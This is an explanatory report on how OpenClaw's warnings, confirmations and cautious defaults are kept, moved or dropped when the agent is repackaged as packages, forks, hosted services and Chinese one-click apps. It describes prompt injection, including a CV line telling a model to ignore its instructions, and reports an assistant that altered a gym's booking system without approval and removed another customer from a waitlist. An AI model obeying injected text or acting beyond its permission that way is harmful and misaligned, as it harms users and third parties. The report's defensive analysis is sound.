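# How safety warnings and defaults are lost when open-source AI agents are repackaged

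## What counts as a safety caveat, and how software is repackaged

Open-source software is software whose authors publish the code and allow anyone to use it, change it and pass it on. Many users never deal with those authors. They get the program from a Linux distribution that packages it, from a company that builds it into an app, from a cloud provider that runs it for them, or preinstalled on a phone. The project that writes the original software is the *upstream*. Everyone who builds on it, packages it or resells it is *downstream*, and so are the people who use the result. A *distributor* is a company or project that delivers someone else's software to users, changed or unchanged. To *repackage* software is to deliver it in a new form.

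Upstream developers usually provide *safety caveats*, which are things meant to limit the risk to users. These include warnings, prompts that ask before the program does something risky, cautious settings, explanations of whom the program suits, and lists of known flaws. Caveats built into the code are copied along with it, but those in a separate file or on a website reach new users only if the distributor includes them. Losing caveats matters much more for an AI agent than for a calculator app, because an agent can act on a computer with its user's own permissions. The main example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent first called Clawdbot. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that it collected more than 250,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub within four months.

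### AI agents, prompt injection and sandboxes

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools such as files, a browser or a command line. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents harder to hijack, formally describes how an agent works in turns. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. On each turn, it either calls a tool or finishes by writing an answer. If it calls a tool, the software adds the result, such as a search result or an email, to the text the model reads before its next turn.

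Agents need wide access to be useful. To sort an inbox, for example, an agent must be able to open it. OpenClaw's developers state in their documentation that the assistant can run any command on the computer, read and write files, use network services, and message anyone if the user connects WhatsApp. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, lists access to local files and systems among the main reasons for OpenClaw's popularity, and adds that the built-in security controls are limited. However, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access.

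An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed a news report in August about an assistant that got its user the gym classes they had asked for by altering the gym's booking system without approval, so it could book further ahead than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo the change.

Attackers usually use *prompt injection*, which is text in a web page, email or file that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may comply because it predicts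 the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's words. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but David C thinks prompt injection may never have such a fix.

A developer also cannot tell the model to ignore all outside instructions. *RAISED* points out that outside text often contains instructions the agent needs, such as a website's request to enter a code from the user's inbox. The risk grows with the agent's access. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that once a model holds credentials or can take actions, an injected instruction can leak data or make unauthorised changes.

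The main defence is to limit what a fooled model can do. A *sandbox* is an environment that restricts what a program can reach, for instance to one folder with no passwords in it. An injected instruction to send off the user's passwords then fails, even if the model tries to follow it, because the model can't reach them. OpenClaw's developers describe their written instructions to the model as "soft guidance only" and rely on sandboxes, limits on tools, approvals and lists of permitted contacts for hard enforcement. However, OpenClaw's sandboxing is off by default.

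### Five kinds of caveat

*Warning text* is the most familiar kind of safety caveat. In OpenClaw's security guide, for example, the developers admit that no "perfectly secure" setup exists and recommend starting with the smallest access that still works. A warning has an effect only if someone reads it and knows what to do next.

A *confirmation* stops the program until the user answers. When a stranger writes to an OpenClaw assistant, the program by default sends back a short code, which expires after an hour, and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. OpenClaw can also prompt the user before it runs commands on the computer, but these prompts are off by default for a single trusted user. OpenClaw's developers defend this default as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". A distributor can therefore be more careful than upstream, for example by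 switching these prompts on.

A *default* is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. OpenClaw's gateway, the process that receives messages and passes on commands, by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on and refuses them if no password or similar credential is in place. A cautious default protects even users who don't know it exists, but changing one line in a configuration file is often enough to undo it.

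A *statement of intended use* describes who the software is for. OpenClaw's developers built it for one trusted operator per gateway and say that it does not securely separate users who distrust each other. Because they never promised that separation, they usually close without action any reports of flaws that assume hostile users on one shared machine. A distributor that puts many unrelated customers on a single gateway therefore cannot rely on the rest of upstream's security advice.

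The last kind is the *record of known flaws and supported versions*. A security advisory is a published notice of a flaw, the versions it affects and the fix. GitHub's *Adding a security policy to your repository* explains that projects can also keep a file named SECURITY.md for listing supported versions and giving instructions on reporting a flaw. Zheng and colleagues describe an entry in the public record for OpenClaw about a flaw in versions before 2026.1.29, which could give an attacker full control of a user's OpenClaw if the user clicked on a malicious link. That entry helps only people who know which version they have.

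### Five forms of repackaging

Confirmations and defaults are usually code, so they stay in the program until somebody changes them. Warnings, statements of intended use and records of flaws are mostly text, and what happens to them depends largely on the form of the new product.

A *package* is a standard archive that an installation tool can fetch and unpack. It includes upstream's defaults and prompts along with the code, unless the packager changes them. Which documents it includes depends on the packaging rules. npm, a widely used package tool for JavaScript, always includes a project's README (its introductory page) and its licence. If the project lists the files to ship, npm leaves out most others, including SECURITY.md if it isn't listed. *Documentation*, a chapter of the Debian Linux distribution's policy, requires a verbatim copy of the licence in every package. Some minimal container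 images, the stripped-down systems on which many servers run, then remove nearly all documentation but keep the copyright files and changelogs. A warning in the README may therefore survive packaging but be removed from the container image, even though the licence can remain intact throughout.

A *fork* is a separately developed copy of a project's code. It starts with almost everything in the original, including README and SECURITY.md, but it can have its own issues, discussions and wikis, according to GitHub's *Forks*. Two problems arise even if nobody deletes any text. The copied SECURITY.md still lists the original project's supported versions and contact address, which may be useless to the fork's users. New advisories also don't reach the fork, because an advisory stays in the repository where it was created, according to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*. GitHub can send automatic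 alerts to projects affected by an advisory, but it may not identify software that includes the code under another name as affected. If the fork's own maintainers publish an advisory, GitHub sends alerts only if the fork has its own package, under a unique name, on a public registry.

In a *bundled app*, the distributor places upstream's program inside a larger one that has its own installer and windows. Upstream's defaults are still in the code, but the app may supply a configuration that overrides them. If upstream wrote a prompt for the command line and the app has no command line, the distributor must either rebuild the prompt as a dialog box or have the software answer it automatically. The README may still be among the app's files, but few users will open it there.

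A *hosted service* runs on the distributor's computers, and the user sees only a web page or a chat window. The user receives no files, so they see written caveats only if the distributor chooses to display them. Some defaults also can't work as originally intended. For example, a gateway that accepts connections only from its own machine can't serve remote customers, so the distributor has to provide a way in, and safety then depends on the distributor's own login. One advantage of hosting is that the distributor can fix a flaw for all customers at once, including those who never read advisories.

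A *preinstalled program* is on the device before the buyer switches it on. The buyer never visits the project's page or runs an installer, and the manufacturer may have set the permissions and answered the first-run questions at the factory. Defaults in the code remain unless the manufacturer changes them. Updates usually come through the manufacturer, so the upstream project's record of flaws is of little use to the owner unless the manufacturer discloses which version is installed.

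### What the MIT licence obliges a distributor to keep

The common open-source licences do little to make distributors pass on upstream's caveats, although a licence would be the obvious place to require it. In *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), the lawyer K. E. Mitchell calls the 171-word MIT licence the most popular of them. It lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the software, provided that every copy or substantial portion includes the copyright notice and the permission notice. Mitchell reads this as a requirement to pass on the licence text, partly so that the warranty disclaimer stays with the software.

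That disclaimer is the only thing resembling a caution that a distributor must keep. The text, which the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* reproduces in full, offers the software "as is", with no warranty, and excludes any liability of the authors. It protects the authors from lawsuits. A reader learns from it that nobody upstream will pay for the damage, and learns nothing about what the damage might be. The licence does not require a distributor to pass on a security guide, a list of known flaws or a cautious setting. In fact it defines "the Software" to include the documentation files, and it lets people modify the software without restriction, so a distributor that cuts the security chapter from the manual is using a right that upstream granted. (Some licences on AI models do carry terms about use, with troubles of their own.)

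The one duty applies only when, as Mitchell puts it, "you give someone a copy", and a hosted service does not clearly give its users a copy of anything. Mitchell writes that makers of installed software often know they must collect the notices in a file or on a "license information" screen, but that web developers as a group had not learned to do so. The model statute behind most American sales law requires certain warranty disclaimers to be conspicuous, which is partly why the disclaimer in the MIT text is in capitals, though Mitchell thinks the capitals put readers off.

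### Kept, moved, replaced or dropped

Repackaging can have one of four outcomes for a caveat. It is *kept* if its substance reaches the new users at a point where it can affect what happens. It is *moved* if it still exists but only where few people look. It is *replaced* if the distributor removes it and adds a safeguard against the same risk. It is *dropped* if it disappears and nothing replaces it.

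Suppose a programmer publishes an agent called Tidy under the MIT licence. Tidy runs from the command line, sorts the files on a computer and deletes duplicates, and it has one caveat of each kind. A company then turns it into a phone app.

| Caveat in Tidy | What happens in the phone app | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the README: Tidy can delete any file on the computer | The phone's operating system confines the app to one folder that the user picks | Replaced |
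| Confirmation: Tidy asks before each deletion | The app has no command line, so the company has the software answer "yes" every time | Dropped |
| Default: deleted files stay in a recycling bin for 30 days | The company leaves the setting alone | Kept |
| Intended use: personal files only, no business records | A sentence in the terms of service | Moved |
| Record of flaws and supported versions on the project's website | The app has its own version number and no link to the record | Dropped |

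The company complies fully with the MIT licence if it puts the licence text on a screen under "About". It may not have intended any harm. The recycling bin was the only safeguard that survived without anyone thinking about it, because it was part of the code. The loss of the confirmation step matters most, because the 30 days in the bin are now the only protection against a mistaken deletion becoming permanent.

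The lost README warning matters much less, and a count of missing warnings would hide this difference. On the phone the warning would be false, since the app cannot touch files outside its folder. A distributor may also remove a feature and its warning together. If a product cannot connect to WhatsApp, its users lose nothing when the advice about WhatsApp disappears, even though nothing replaces it. Other warnings protected very few people in the first place. Zheng and colleagues argue that non-technical users of OpenClaw face three obstacles in a row: they do not understand the risk as security writers describe it, they cannot tell what to do about it, and they lack the skill to carry out the fix. A sandbox that is already on helps such users more than a page of advice on how to set one up. Similarly, David C would design these systems to rely more on fixed safeguards that limit what the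 system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

However, a safeguard replaces a warning only for the risk it covers. Suppose the makers of the Tidy app later let it read email so that it can file attachments. Limiting the agent to a single folder still protects the rest of the phone, but it does not protect the mailbox, and a hostile message could now make the agent misuse whatever access to the mail the user has granted. As David C also points out, prompt injection remains a risk after every known defence, and the people who bear that risk need to know about it. A distributor can greatly reduce the danger with sandboxes and narrow permissions, but as long as its agent reads text from strangers and can act on it, no safeguard now available fully replaces the warning about prompt injection.

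## OpenClaw's warnings, and installers that accept them for the user

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and took its present name on 30 January 2026, one day after the network company Cloudflare (2026) announced a way to run it on Cloudflare's computers. By 26 August it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral* (2026), and companies had begun to sell products built on it.

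### What a new user read in early 2026

Someone who installs OpenClaw on their own computer goes through *onboarding*, a series of questions in a terminal window about which model to use, which chat apps to connect and so on. In January 2026, with version 2026.1.15, the developers put a security notice before these questions. In the notice, which was mild at first, they explained that agents could run commands and read and write files, and advised beginners to start with the sandbox and few permissions.

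They soon rewrote the notice, which had told beginners how to start. They now described the program as a hobby project, still in beta, that a bad prompt could trick into doing unsafe things, and wrote, "If you're not comfortable with basic security and access control, don't run Clawdbot." They told such people to ask someone experienced for help before enabling any tools or exposing the program to the internet. This matters for everything built on OpenClaw afterwards, because a one-click product mostly attracts the people they had warned against running it.

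The warning also contained a recommended baseline, which OpenClaw's source code from early 2026 gives in full:

- Accept messages only from approved contacts, and in group chats react only when someone mentions the agent by name.
- Use the sandbox, and give the agent as few tools as possible.
- Keep passwords and similar secrets out of any folder the agent can read.
- Choose the strongest available model for an agent that has tools or reads messages from strangers.

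Below this, the developers asked users to run an automatic security check regularly and marked the security guide "Must read". Users then saw the question "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky. Continue?" The preselected answer was no, so pressing Enter without changing it ended the installation.

### One trusted operator, and the defaults that follow

OpenClaw's guide, *Security* (2026), gives reasons for the two positions described earlier, that no setup is perfectly secure and that each gateway should serve one trusted operator. In the developers' experience, most failures happen because "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," rather than through clever attacks. The guide therefore advises users to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act and what it may touch, and to consider the model last, on the assumption that somebody will manage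 to manipulate it.

OpenClaw's example of a bad setup is a company that lets everyone in its Slack workspace message one agent. Each employee can use the agent to reach anything it has access to, including files and credentials that the employee couldn't open personally. Giving each employee a separate conversation history protects some privacy but doesn't limit this access, because everyone still shares one agent with one set of permissions.

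The defaults in late February followed the same order of priorities. The protections that control who can reach the agent were on, while the sandbox and the approval prompts, which limit what a manipulated agent can do, were off. The default location for running commands was "sandbox", which could mislead even a careful reader, because commands ran on the host machine unless sandboxing itself was turned on.

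OpenClaw's undated security programme page gives a different account, in which the program by default refuses any command that isn't on an approved list and asks the user. The two descriptions can't both be true of the same version. The page also lists "explicit approval for sensitive actions" among its future engineering goals, which fits the February guide better. A distributor who had read only the programme page might well leave out an approval step, believing that OpenClaw already had one.

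Distributors could also lose some of OpenClaw's cautious settings by skipping onboarding. Defaults in a program's code usually survive repackaging, but those set by an installer are lost if the distributor doesn't use it. Without onboarding, OpenClaw put direct messages from all senders into one shared conversation, so one person's messages could leak into the answers another person received. Onboarding on a local machine changed this to a separate conversation for each sender. A company that wrote its own configuration file instead would get the shared conversation, unless someone there knew about the difference.

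### The --accept-risk flag, step by step

A question in a terminal needs a person to answer it, which is a nuisance for an administrator setting up fifty servers or a cloud company preparing an image (a ready-made copy of a whole system that customers can start with a click). Clawdbot's developers planned for this by adding an option, `--accept-risk`, in the same version that introduced the notice.

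1. The author of a setup script calls onboarding in its non-interactive mode, which asks no questions.
2. If the script lacks `--accept-risk`, onboarding stops with an error before it has changed anything. The error message contains a link to the security documentation and also the command to run instead, with the flag already in it.
3. The author adds the flag. Onboarding now stores credentials and settings, and can install OpenClaw as a permanent background service, without asking anyone.
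4. Whoever runs the script afterwards gets the same result and sees neither the warning nor the question.

OpenClaw's *CLI automation* explains that unattended setup can write credentials "without a confirmation prompt, so the flag is the explicit risk acknowledgement". The flag also works in interactive setup. The code from early 2026 checks for the flag first and, if it is present, skips both the warning text and the confirmation prompt.

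Suppose an engineer at a hosting company writes such a script. She reads the warning and adds the flag that accepts it, because her test server holds nothing of value. The company then turns the result into an image, and ten thousand customers start it and connect their mailboxes. Her acceptance now counts for all of them, although she considered only the risk to the test server. The agent can read the customers' mail, and they don't know there was a warning to accept.

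The flag makes sense for its intended use, where the administrator who types it also runs the servers and is responsible for what happens on them. Anyone reviewing a script can also search for it. *Fix issue #107* (rexlunae, 2026) took a blunter approach in a separate program, RustyClaw, by making its unattended mode skip the request for an acknowledgement, because a prompt defeats the purpose of unattended setup. That reasoning is correct as far as it goes, and OpenClaw's developers face the same constraint, but they might have tied the acknowledgement to something.

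The general risk flag, `--accept-risk`, does not cover new third-party plugins, which are add-ons by other programmers. The script's author has to review the plugin's code and the capabilities it declares, and then consent with a second flag that applies only to that one operation. `--accept-risk` has no such limits. It isn't tied to a particular person or version, so a script written in January and run in June accepts the June warning, even if the warning has changed since January.

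OpenClaw itself publishes the clearest examples of commands that pass the flag. Its current automation page has fourteen ready-made onboarding commands, one for nearly every common model provider, and all of them include `--accept-risk`. The page explains the flag in its opening lines, but a person who copies a command from further down accepts the risk by pasting it. The basic example in an earlier version, OpenClaw's *CLI Automation*, lacked the flag. Under the rule in force since January, that command would have failed, but the user would at least have seen the error message and its link.

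DigitalOcean's cloud image adds several protections of its own. Its setup generates a random credential for the gateway, limits the rate of incoming traffic with a firewall, and runs OpenClaw in a container under an account without administrator rights. These measures protect the customer's server whether or not the setup script accepted the warning on the customer's behalf. They do much less to protect the mailbox or chat account that the customer connects afterwards, because the agent needs access to those accounts to work.

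### Two distributors that wrote their own notice

Cloudflare's version, Moltworker, runs OpenClaw in a container on Cloudflare's network. At the top of the README, Cloudflare warns that the project is a proof of concept, is not officially supported and may break at any time, and adds "Use at your own risk." The install button is directly below this notice. NVIDIA let visitors to its GTC conference install OpenClaw in a hands-on session called Build-A-Claw. In a far longer notice for that session, NVIDIA tells participants to use a clean device or virtual machine with no personal data on it.

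Neither company reprinted OpenClaw's warning, so the comparison has to go point by point.

| OpenClaw's warning, early 2026 | Moltworker's README | Build-A-Claw's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hobby project in beta | "Experimental", a proof of concept | A demo, unfit for production use |
| Not for people without basic security knowledge | Nothing comparable | Nothing comparable, though event staff recommend which add-ons to use |
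| A bad prompt can trick the agent | Nothing, apart from a link to OpenClaw's documentation | One of four risks that NVIDIA explains |
| Approve who may contact the agent | Login service, gateway credential and approval of each device, all required | Advice to require authentication |
| Use a sandbox | The container on Cloudflare's network | Advice to use a clean or virtual machine |
| Keep secrets out of reach | No such advice | Advice never to connect real accounts |

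Cloudflare's notice is mainly about reliability. It warns that Moltworker might stop working, but doesn't mention what it might do while running. Cloudflare did turn the advice about access into required steps, since in normal use the control page stays closed until the user has set up the login and approved a device. The container also keeps the agent away from the files on the user's own computer. For these two risks, this is *replacement*. The warning about prompt injection has *moved* to a link at the bottom of a long page, and no safeguard in the README deals with a hostile message in a chat or on a web page that the agent is allowed to read.

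By contrast, NVIDIA's notice explains more than upstream's, including data leaks, malicious code, unapproved actions and manipulation through outside content. It also tells participants to remove OpenClaw and cancel every credential when they have finished. Nearly all of it is advice that participants have to carry out themselves. The closing paragraphs make them solely responsible for their configuration and exclude NVIDIA's liability as far as the law allows. The rule against connecting real accounts is practical for an afternoon at a conference, but somebody who wants an assistant to sort their actual inbox can't follow it.

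A prominent notice can also spread to other distributions. The programmer liorwn's *openclaw-cloudflare*, a simplified community template for running OpenClaw on Cloudflare, has a notice that closely resembles Moltworker's, including the words "Use at your own risk." It too concerns stability and official support. If liorwn copied the notice from Moltworker, the gap in Moltworker's wording was copied with it.

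### Tighter access, and a shorter warning

OpenClaw's developers kept changing both the defaults and the warning text. They made the rules for access to the gateway stricter. In mid-January the gateway required a credential only if the user had configured one, but by late February it refused all connections without one. According to the notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), the installer now stops, before changing anything, if the installation would open OpenClaw to a network without authentication. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* says that the gateway also refuses to start with a blank password or with one of the placeholder passwords printed in published examples, which helps protect people who copy a script without reading anything.

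On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw's gateway by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Inside a container, it listens by default on every network interface, because connections from outside the container would otherwise fail, but it still requires authentication. A company that runs OpenClaw in a container, as many hosting services do, therefore gets a more open default without changing any code.

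OpenClaw's developers revised the warning at least twice more. In one revision, they added that the program is by default a personal agent for one trusted operator, and that people who share an agent also share its powers. They also changed the final question to make users confirm they understood that OpenClaw is meant for one person by default and that sharing it requires stricter settings. These are probably the most important sentences in the notice for a company planning to host many customers, but such a company is also the most likely to install by script and never see them. Release 2026.8.1 then reworded the security guidance in plain language.

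The larger change was that only some users see the full notice. OpenClaw's *FAQ*, which uses release 2026.9.3 in its examples, says that onboarding starts with a one-line pointer to the security guide, then offers Quick start or Custom setup. Only Custom setup shows the full security note and asks the user to confirm it. Quick start "records the security acknowledgment" by itself, according to OpenClaw's setup guide, and by default it also gives the agent full access. People who pick Quick start therefore have the warning accepted for them, like the customers of a company whose script contained `--accept-risk`, although they do see the one-line pointer.

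OpenClaw itself has moved its warning to a place where fewer people will look. This weakens the complaint that distributors strip away upstream warnings, at least for products based on recent versions, because a distributor that copied the Quick start faithfully would have only one line of warning to pass on. OpenClaw's *Security* overview page has also become more reassuring. The developers now write there that the program "ships with conservative defaults" and that users who keep them are "in good shape". The defaults they list concern who can contact the agent, but a reader could easily take them as an assurance about what the agent can do once contacted, and the Quick start gives it full access.

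Some users now get a fuller warning from a distributor than from OpenClaw itself. NVIDIA's installation guide begins by cautioning that OpenClaw can access files and execute commands, and that data exposure and malicious code are real risks. It tells users to read OpenClaw's own security disclaimer and to accept only if they agree. It then tells them to choose Quick start. In the onboarding that OpenClaw's FAQ describes, users who choose this option see a one-line disclaimer.

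### Whether anyone reads the warning

Losing these warnings might matter little if people click through them anyway, and there is some support for that view among OpenClaw tutorials and users. Codecademy's *Open Claw tutorial* reduces the risk question to one item in a list of steps, "confirm you want to continue", and follows it with an assurance that QuickStart comes with safe defaults. A learner working through the list will answer yes because it is the next step.

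Other users do stop at the warning. One user of the Chinese programming site Juejin saw it during installation, asked an AI model to explain it, and published the explanation with the original and a translation. The translation keeps the instruction that people unfamiliar with basic security should not run OpenClaw, but the AI's explanation, in which no distributor was involved, softened it to a suggestion to let someone experienced help with the installation.

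Better evidence comes from *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which recorded what Chrome and Firefox users did when a security warning appeared. For most of the warnings studied, the majority of users turned back. The exception was Chrome's warning about faulty website certificates, which most users went past. Behaviour depended heavily on which warning it was and how the browser presented it, so the claim that users ignore warnings is too general.

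It is unclear how far this applies to OpenClaw. A browser warning appears when the danger arises, and a user who heeds it gives up only one web page. OpenClaw's warning appears during installation, perhaps weeks before the first hostile email arrives, and heeding it means giving up a program the user has just decided to install, so fewer people probably do. This is a good argument for distributors to rely on safeguards like Cloudflare's compulsory login, and for OpenClaw's developers to turn on more protections by default.

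Even if few users would stop at the warning, that is a poor reason to accept it for them. If one person in twenty would decline, an image with ten thousand customers and the flag in its script sets up agents for five hundred such people, likely including many of the beginners for whom the developers wrote the warning. Some of the others would have continued, but only after moving a file of passwords out of the agent's reach, as the baseline advises. A hosting company can let customers decline or take precautions by showing the warning once in its own interface, before they connect their first account.

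## One-click OpenClaw products in China, and the official warnings that followed

On Friday 6 March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have OpenClaw installed on their laptops. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) reports that engineers from the company's cloud unit helped students, retirees and office workers. Elsewhere, engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) to install the program on site, and charged again to remove it if the customer changed their mind. People called this "raising a lobster", after OpenClaw's red logo.

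OpenClaw's developers had told beginners to ask someone experienced for help, and the people in the queue did so. Far more people got their agent from a one-click product. They had no engineer to ask, so they depended on whatever the product's maker told them.

### Cloud services, desktop apps and phones

The hosted services came first. Tencent Cloud was working on a template for one-click setup by January, according to Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026). On 17 February Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, introduced Kimi Claw, which sets up OpenClaw in the company's cloud in about a minute. MiniMax, another model developer, followed with MaxClaw on 26 February, according to GMT8 Press' *Minimax launches MaxClaw* (2026). Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, launched ArkClaw on 9 March to make OpenClaw easier for ordinary users, according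 to CnTechPost's *ByteDance joins OpenClaw race with launch of cloud-based ArkClaw* (2026). Also in March, Alibaba Cloud released JVS Claw, a phone app for people who can't code, and Baidu AI Cloud released DuClaw, which needs only a web browser.

QClaw is a desktop app from Tencent's PC Manager team that packages OpenClaw to run on the user's own computer and take orders through chat apps. Tencent was still testing it internally on 9 March, according to TechNode's *Tencent reportedly tests QClaw AI agent with one-click OpenClaw deployment* (2026). The Chinese version came out later that month and drew more than a million users in ten days, Tencent told TechNode in April (*Tencent's QClaw opens international beta*, 2026). Tencent also said that it had built the international version in five days and that QClaw had written 99% of the code. The models Tencent provides with QClaw include GLM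 models from Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer. Moonshot has also released desktop and Android versions of Kimi Claw.

Xiaomi presented its phone agent, miclaw, as its own product, running on its MiMo model, though its founder Lei Jun called it a "mobile lobster". Miclaw had no upstream warning to pass on, but Xiaomi gave users a similar one. It advised them to back up their data first and try the agent in a controlled environment, and it limited the test that began on 6 March to invited users, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026). Among these companies, Xiaomi came closest to OpenClaw's original position that the program was an experiment for people who knew what they were doing.

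### What three makers told their users

The makers of QClaw, Kimi Claw and MaxClaw all wrote their own texts instead of reprinting OpenClaw's warning. The QClaw column describes the international version.

| OpenClaw's advice, early 2026 | QClaw | Kimi Claw | MaxClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not for people without basic security knowledge | For people without "the technical know-how" | "No terminal commands" | "More beginner-friendly" than OpenClaw |
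| A bad prompt can trick the agent | A mention of prompt injection on the safety page | A general risk notice in the Android app, none in the cloud or desktop guides | Nothing on the launch page or in its FAQ |
| Keep secrets out of reach | Detailed advice on the safety page | Advice in the Android guide | Nothing on the launch page or in its FAQ |
| Use a sandbox and few tools | Separate consent for each permission | A cloud server, or a list of blocked apps on Android | A cloud server |
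| Choose the strongest model | Tencent assigns one | Kimi K2.6 by default | MiniMax M2.7 |

All three reversed OpenClaw's statement of intended use. MiniMax's *AI Agents Reimagined for Non-Technical Users* compares the two products in a chart that marks "Requires coding knowledge" with a cross, as one of OpenClaw's faults. OpenClaw's developers had given much the same fact as a reason for beginners not to use it. They may not have minded the change, since Lin's *Tencent opens international beta for AI agent product QClaw* reports that Peter Steinberger publicly endorsed QClaw's international release. A distributor can also fairly argue that the warning was about setup, which the distributor now handles for the user.

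However, one of MiniMax's own testimonials describes more than setup. A small-business owner who says she understands "nothing about engineering" used MaxClaw to create a customer service agent. Such an agent reads messages from strangers, although OpenClaw is meant for one trusted operator. The launch page doesn't mention separate, narrower permissions for that agent.

The loss of OpenClaw's advice to choose the strongest model was less obvious. In QClaw, Tencent allocates models according to availability, capability and other operational factors, and doesn't guarantee any particular one. Users can still follow the advice by connecting their own model with an API key (a credential for paid access), but Tencent designed QClaw so that beginners wouldn't have to do that kind of setup.

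#### QClaw: cautions that grow with distance from the launch page

In its launch statement of 21 April, Tencent (2026) promises a running agent within three minutes and gives no warnings. It says a security module called Claw Gateway offers "end-to-end protection", including detection of malicious instructions and harmful skills (add-ons that teach an agent new tasks). It also says QClaw processes all data "within the user environment".

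The help pages are more cautious. Tencent's *What QClaw Can Do on Your Computer* lists each permission with examples, warns that some actions can't be undone, and states that "the possibility of an attack or unintended behavior is not zero". Tencent advises users to create a separate folder for QClaw and never to give it access to folders containing passwords or financial records. The page also says that QClaw sends task data to outside model providers and that Tencent may store some of it temporarily on its own servers, which contradicts the launch statement about data. The term "prompt injection" appears once, as a possible cause of suspicious behaviour, and is not explained.

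Tencent's *QClaw Safety Guide* (2026) recommends that the app ask for approval before it deletes files, sends email, changes the system or downloads anything. It also lists steps for emergencies, such as restoring files from a backup and sending apologies.

Tencent's service agreement of 16 April has the most complete list of dangers. It includes deleting files, sending emails and executing commands among the actions that may be irreversible (Tencent, 2026). By default, QClaw asks for a second confirmation before operations that Tencent classes as sensitive. This is more cautious than OpenClaw, whose approval prompts are off by default. Users can skip QClaw's confirmations by switching to an "auto-execute" mode. Tencent strongly recommends turning this mode off whenever the user isn't actively supervising, but this advice is hard to reconcile with the app's main attraction, which is controlling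 a computer remotely.

Tencent excludes liability for the agent's actions as far as the law allows, whether or not auto-execute was on. QClaw scans new skills and flags dangerous ones, but users can override the flag and then bear the consequences alone. For plug-ins, a separate kind of extension, Tencent replaced the warning with a ban on all but QClaw's own.

In March, a Shanghai consultant surnamed Luo told The Wire China that he had asked QClaw to sort his files into two folders and it had permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports for clients. It is unclear from his account whether the app asked him first.

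#### Kimi Claw: one notice, on one of three versions

Moonshot's article introducing the cloud version, published under the Kimi name (Kimi, 2026), offers more than 5,000 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and includes no security warning. One of its sample prompts has the agent search for a market-data skill, install it and use it without the user looking at the code. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security firm Koi Security first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, and that later reports put the total at 1,184.

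The Android version is the exception, because Moonshot tells users on Kimi's welcome screen, before setup starts, that OpenClaw "may involve privacy and security risks" and asks them to use it with caution. The warning is vague, but users see it while they can still decide against installing. Moonshot also recommends using a spare phone and asks users to remove or isolate sensitive data beforehand. The desktop version can manage files on the user's main computer, yet Kimi's setup guide for it goes from download to choosing the agent's nickname without any such notice.

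On Android, Moonshot also blocks the agent from a list of banking, payment, securities and insurance apps, a safeguard that OpenClaw lacks. This protects beginners better than written advice does, but only for the apps listed, and the list has gaps. Its twenty banks are all Chinese, although Moonshot's app is also on Google Play. The list also includes WeChat, because of the private messages and payments there, yet the same guide suggests asking the agent to open WeChat and check the latest messages.

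#### The fullest warning is in a contract

Tencent Cloud sells a connector that links its own agent platform to an OpenClaw agent on a rented server. Tencent Cloud's *Lighthouse OpenClaw Connector Plugin Service Agreement* (2026) describes the agent's operations as possibly "unpredictable and irreversible", which is blunter than anything in QClaw's launch statement. It lists nine kinds of risk, from misunderstood instructions to stolen credentials, but even this list omits prompt injection.

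In this contract, Tencent Cloud calls itself a "neutral technical service platform" and describes OpenClaw as software from an independent third party. It limits its total liability to $100 and requires the customer to cover claims that other people bring against Tencent Cloud because of the agent. The warning is detailed and mostly accurate, but it has moved into a document whose main purpose is to assign liability.

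### What cloud hosting protects

Several makers offered cloud isolation to address the risk. Baidu runs DuClaw in isolated cloud environments, and Kimi's *Deploy OpenClaw in seconds* labels its cloud option "Isolated data". For someone who would otherwise install OpenClaw on the family computer, this replaces part of OpenClaw's advice, because a manipulated agent on Baidu's server can't read tax returns stored on that computer.

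As with DigitalOcean's image, cloud hosting does less to protect anything the user connects afterwards, such as the workplace apps Feishu and WeCom with Kimi Claw, or Slack with MaxClaw. According to Caixin, Volcano Engine's own engineers cautioned that moving OpenClaw to the cloud does not by itself remove the risk. They also wanted separate private networks, sandboxes and audit logs.

Renting a server with OpenClaw on it leaves even more to the customer. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* warns that attackers can take over a badly configured server completely. Few distributors have written anything so direct, but it is a help page that customers have to look for. Updating can also be awkward. According to Alibaba Cloud's *OpenClaw FAQ*, customers put the company's OpenClaw image on an existing server by resetting the machine, which erases the system disk.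 The image contains version 2026.5.19, which predates the stricter installer of August.

### "Extremely fragile": the notices of February and March

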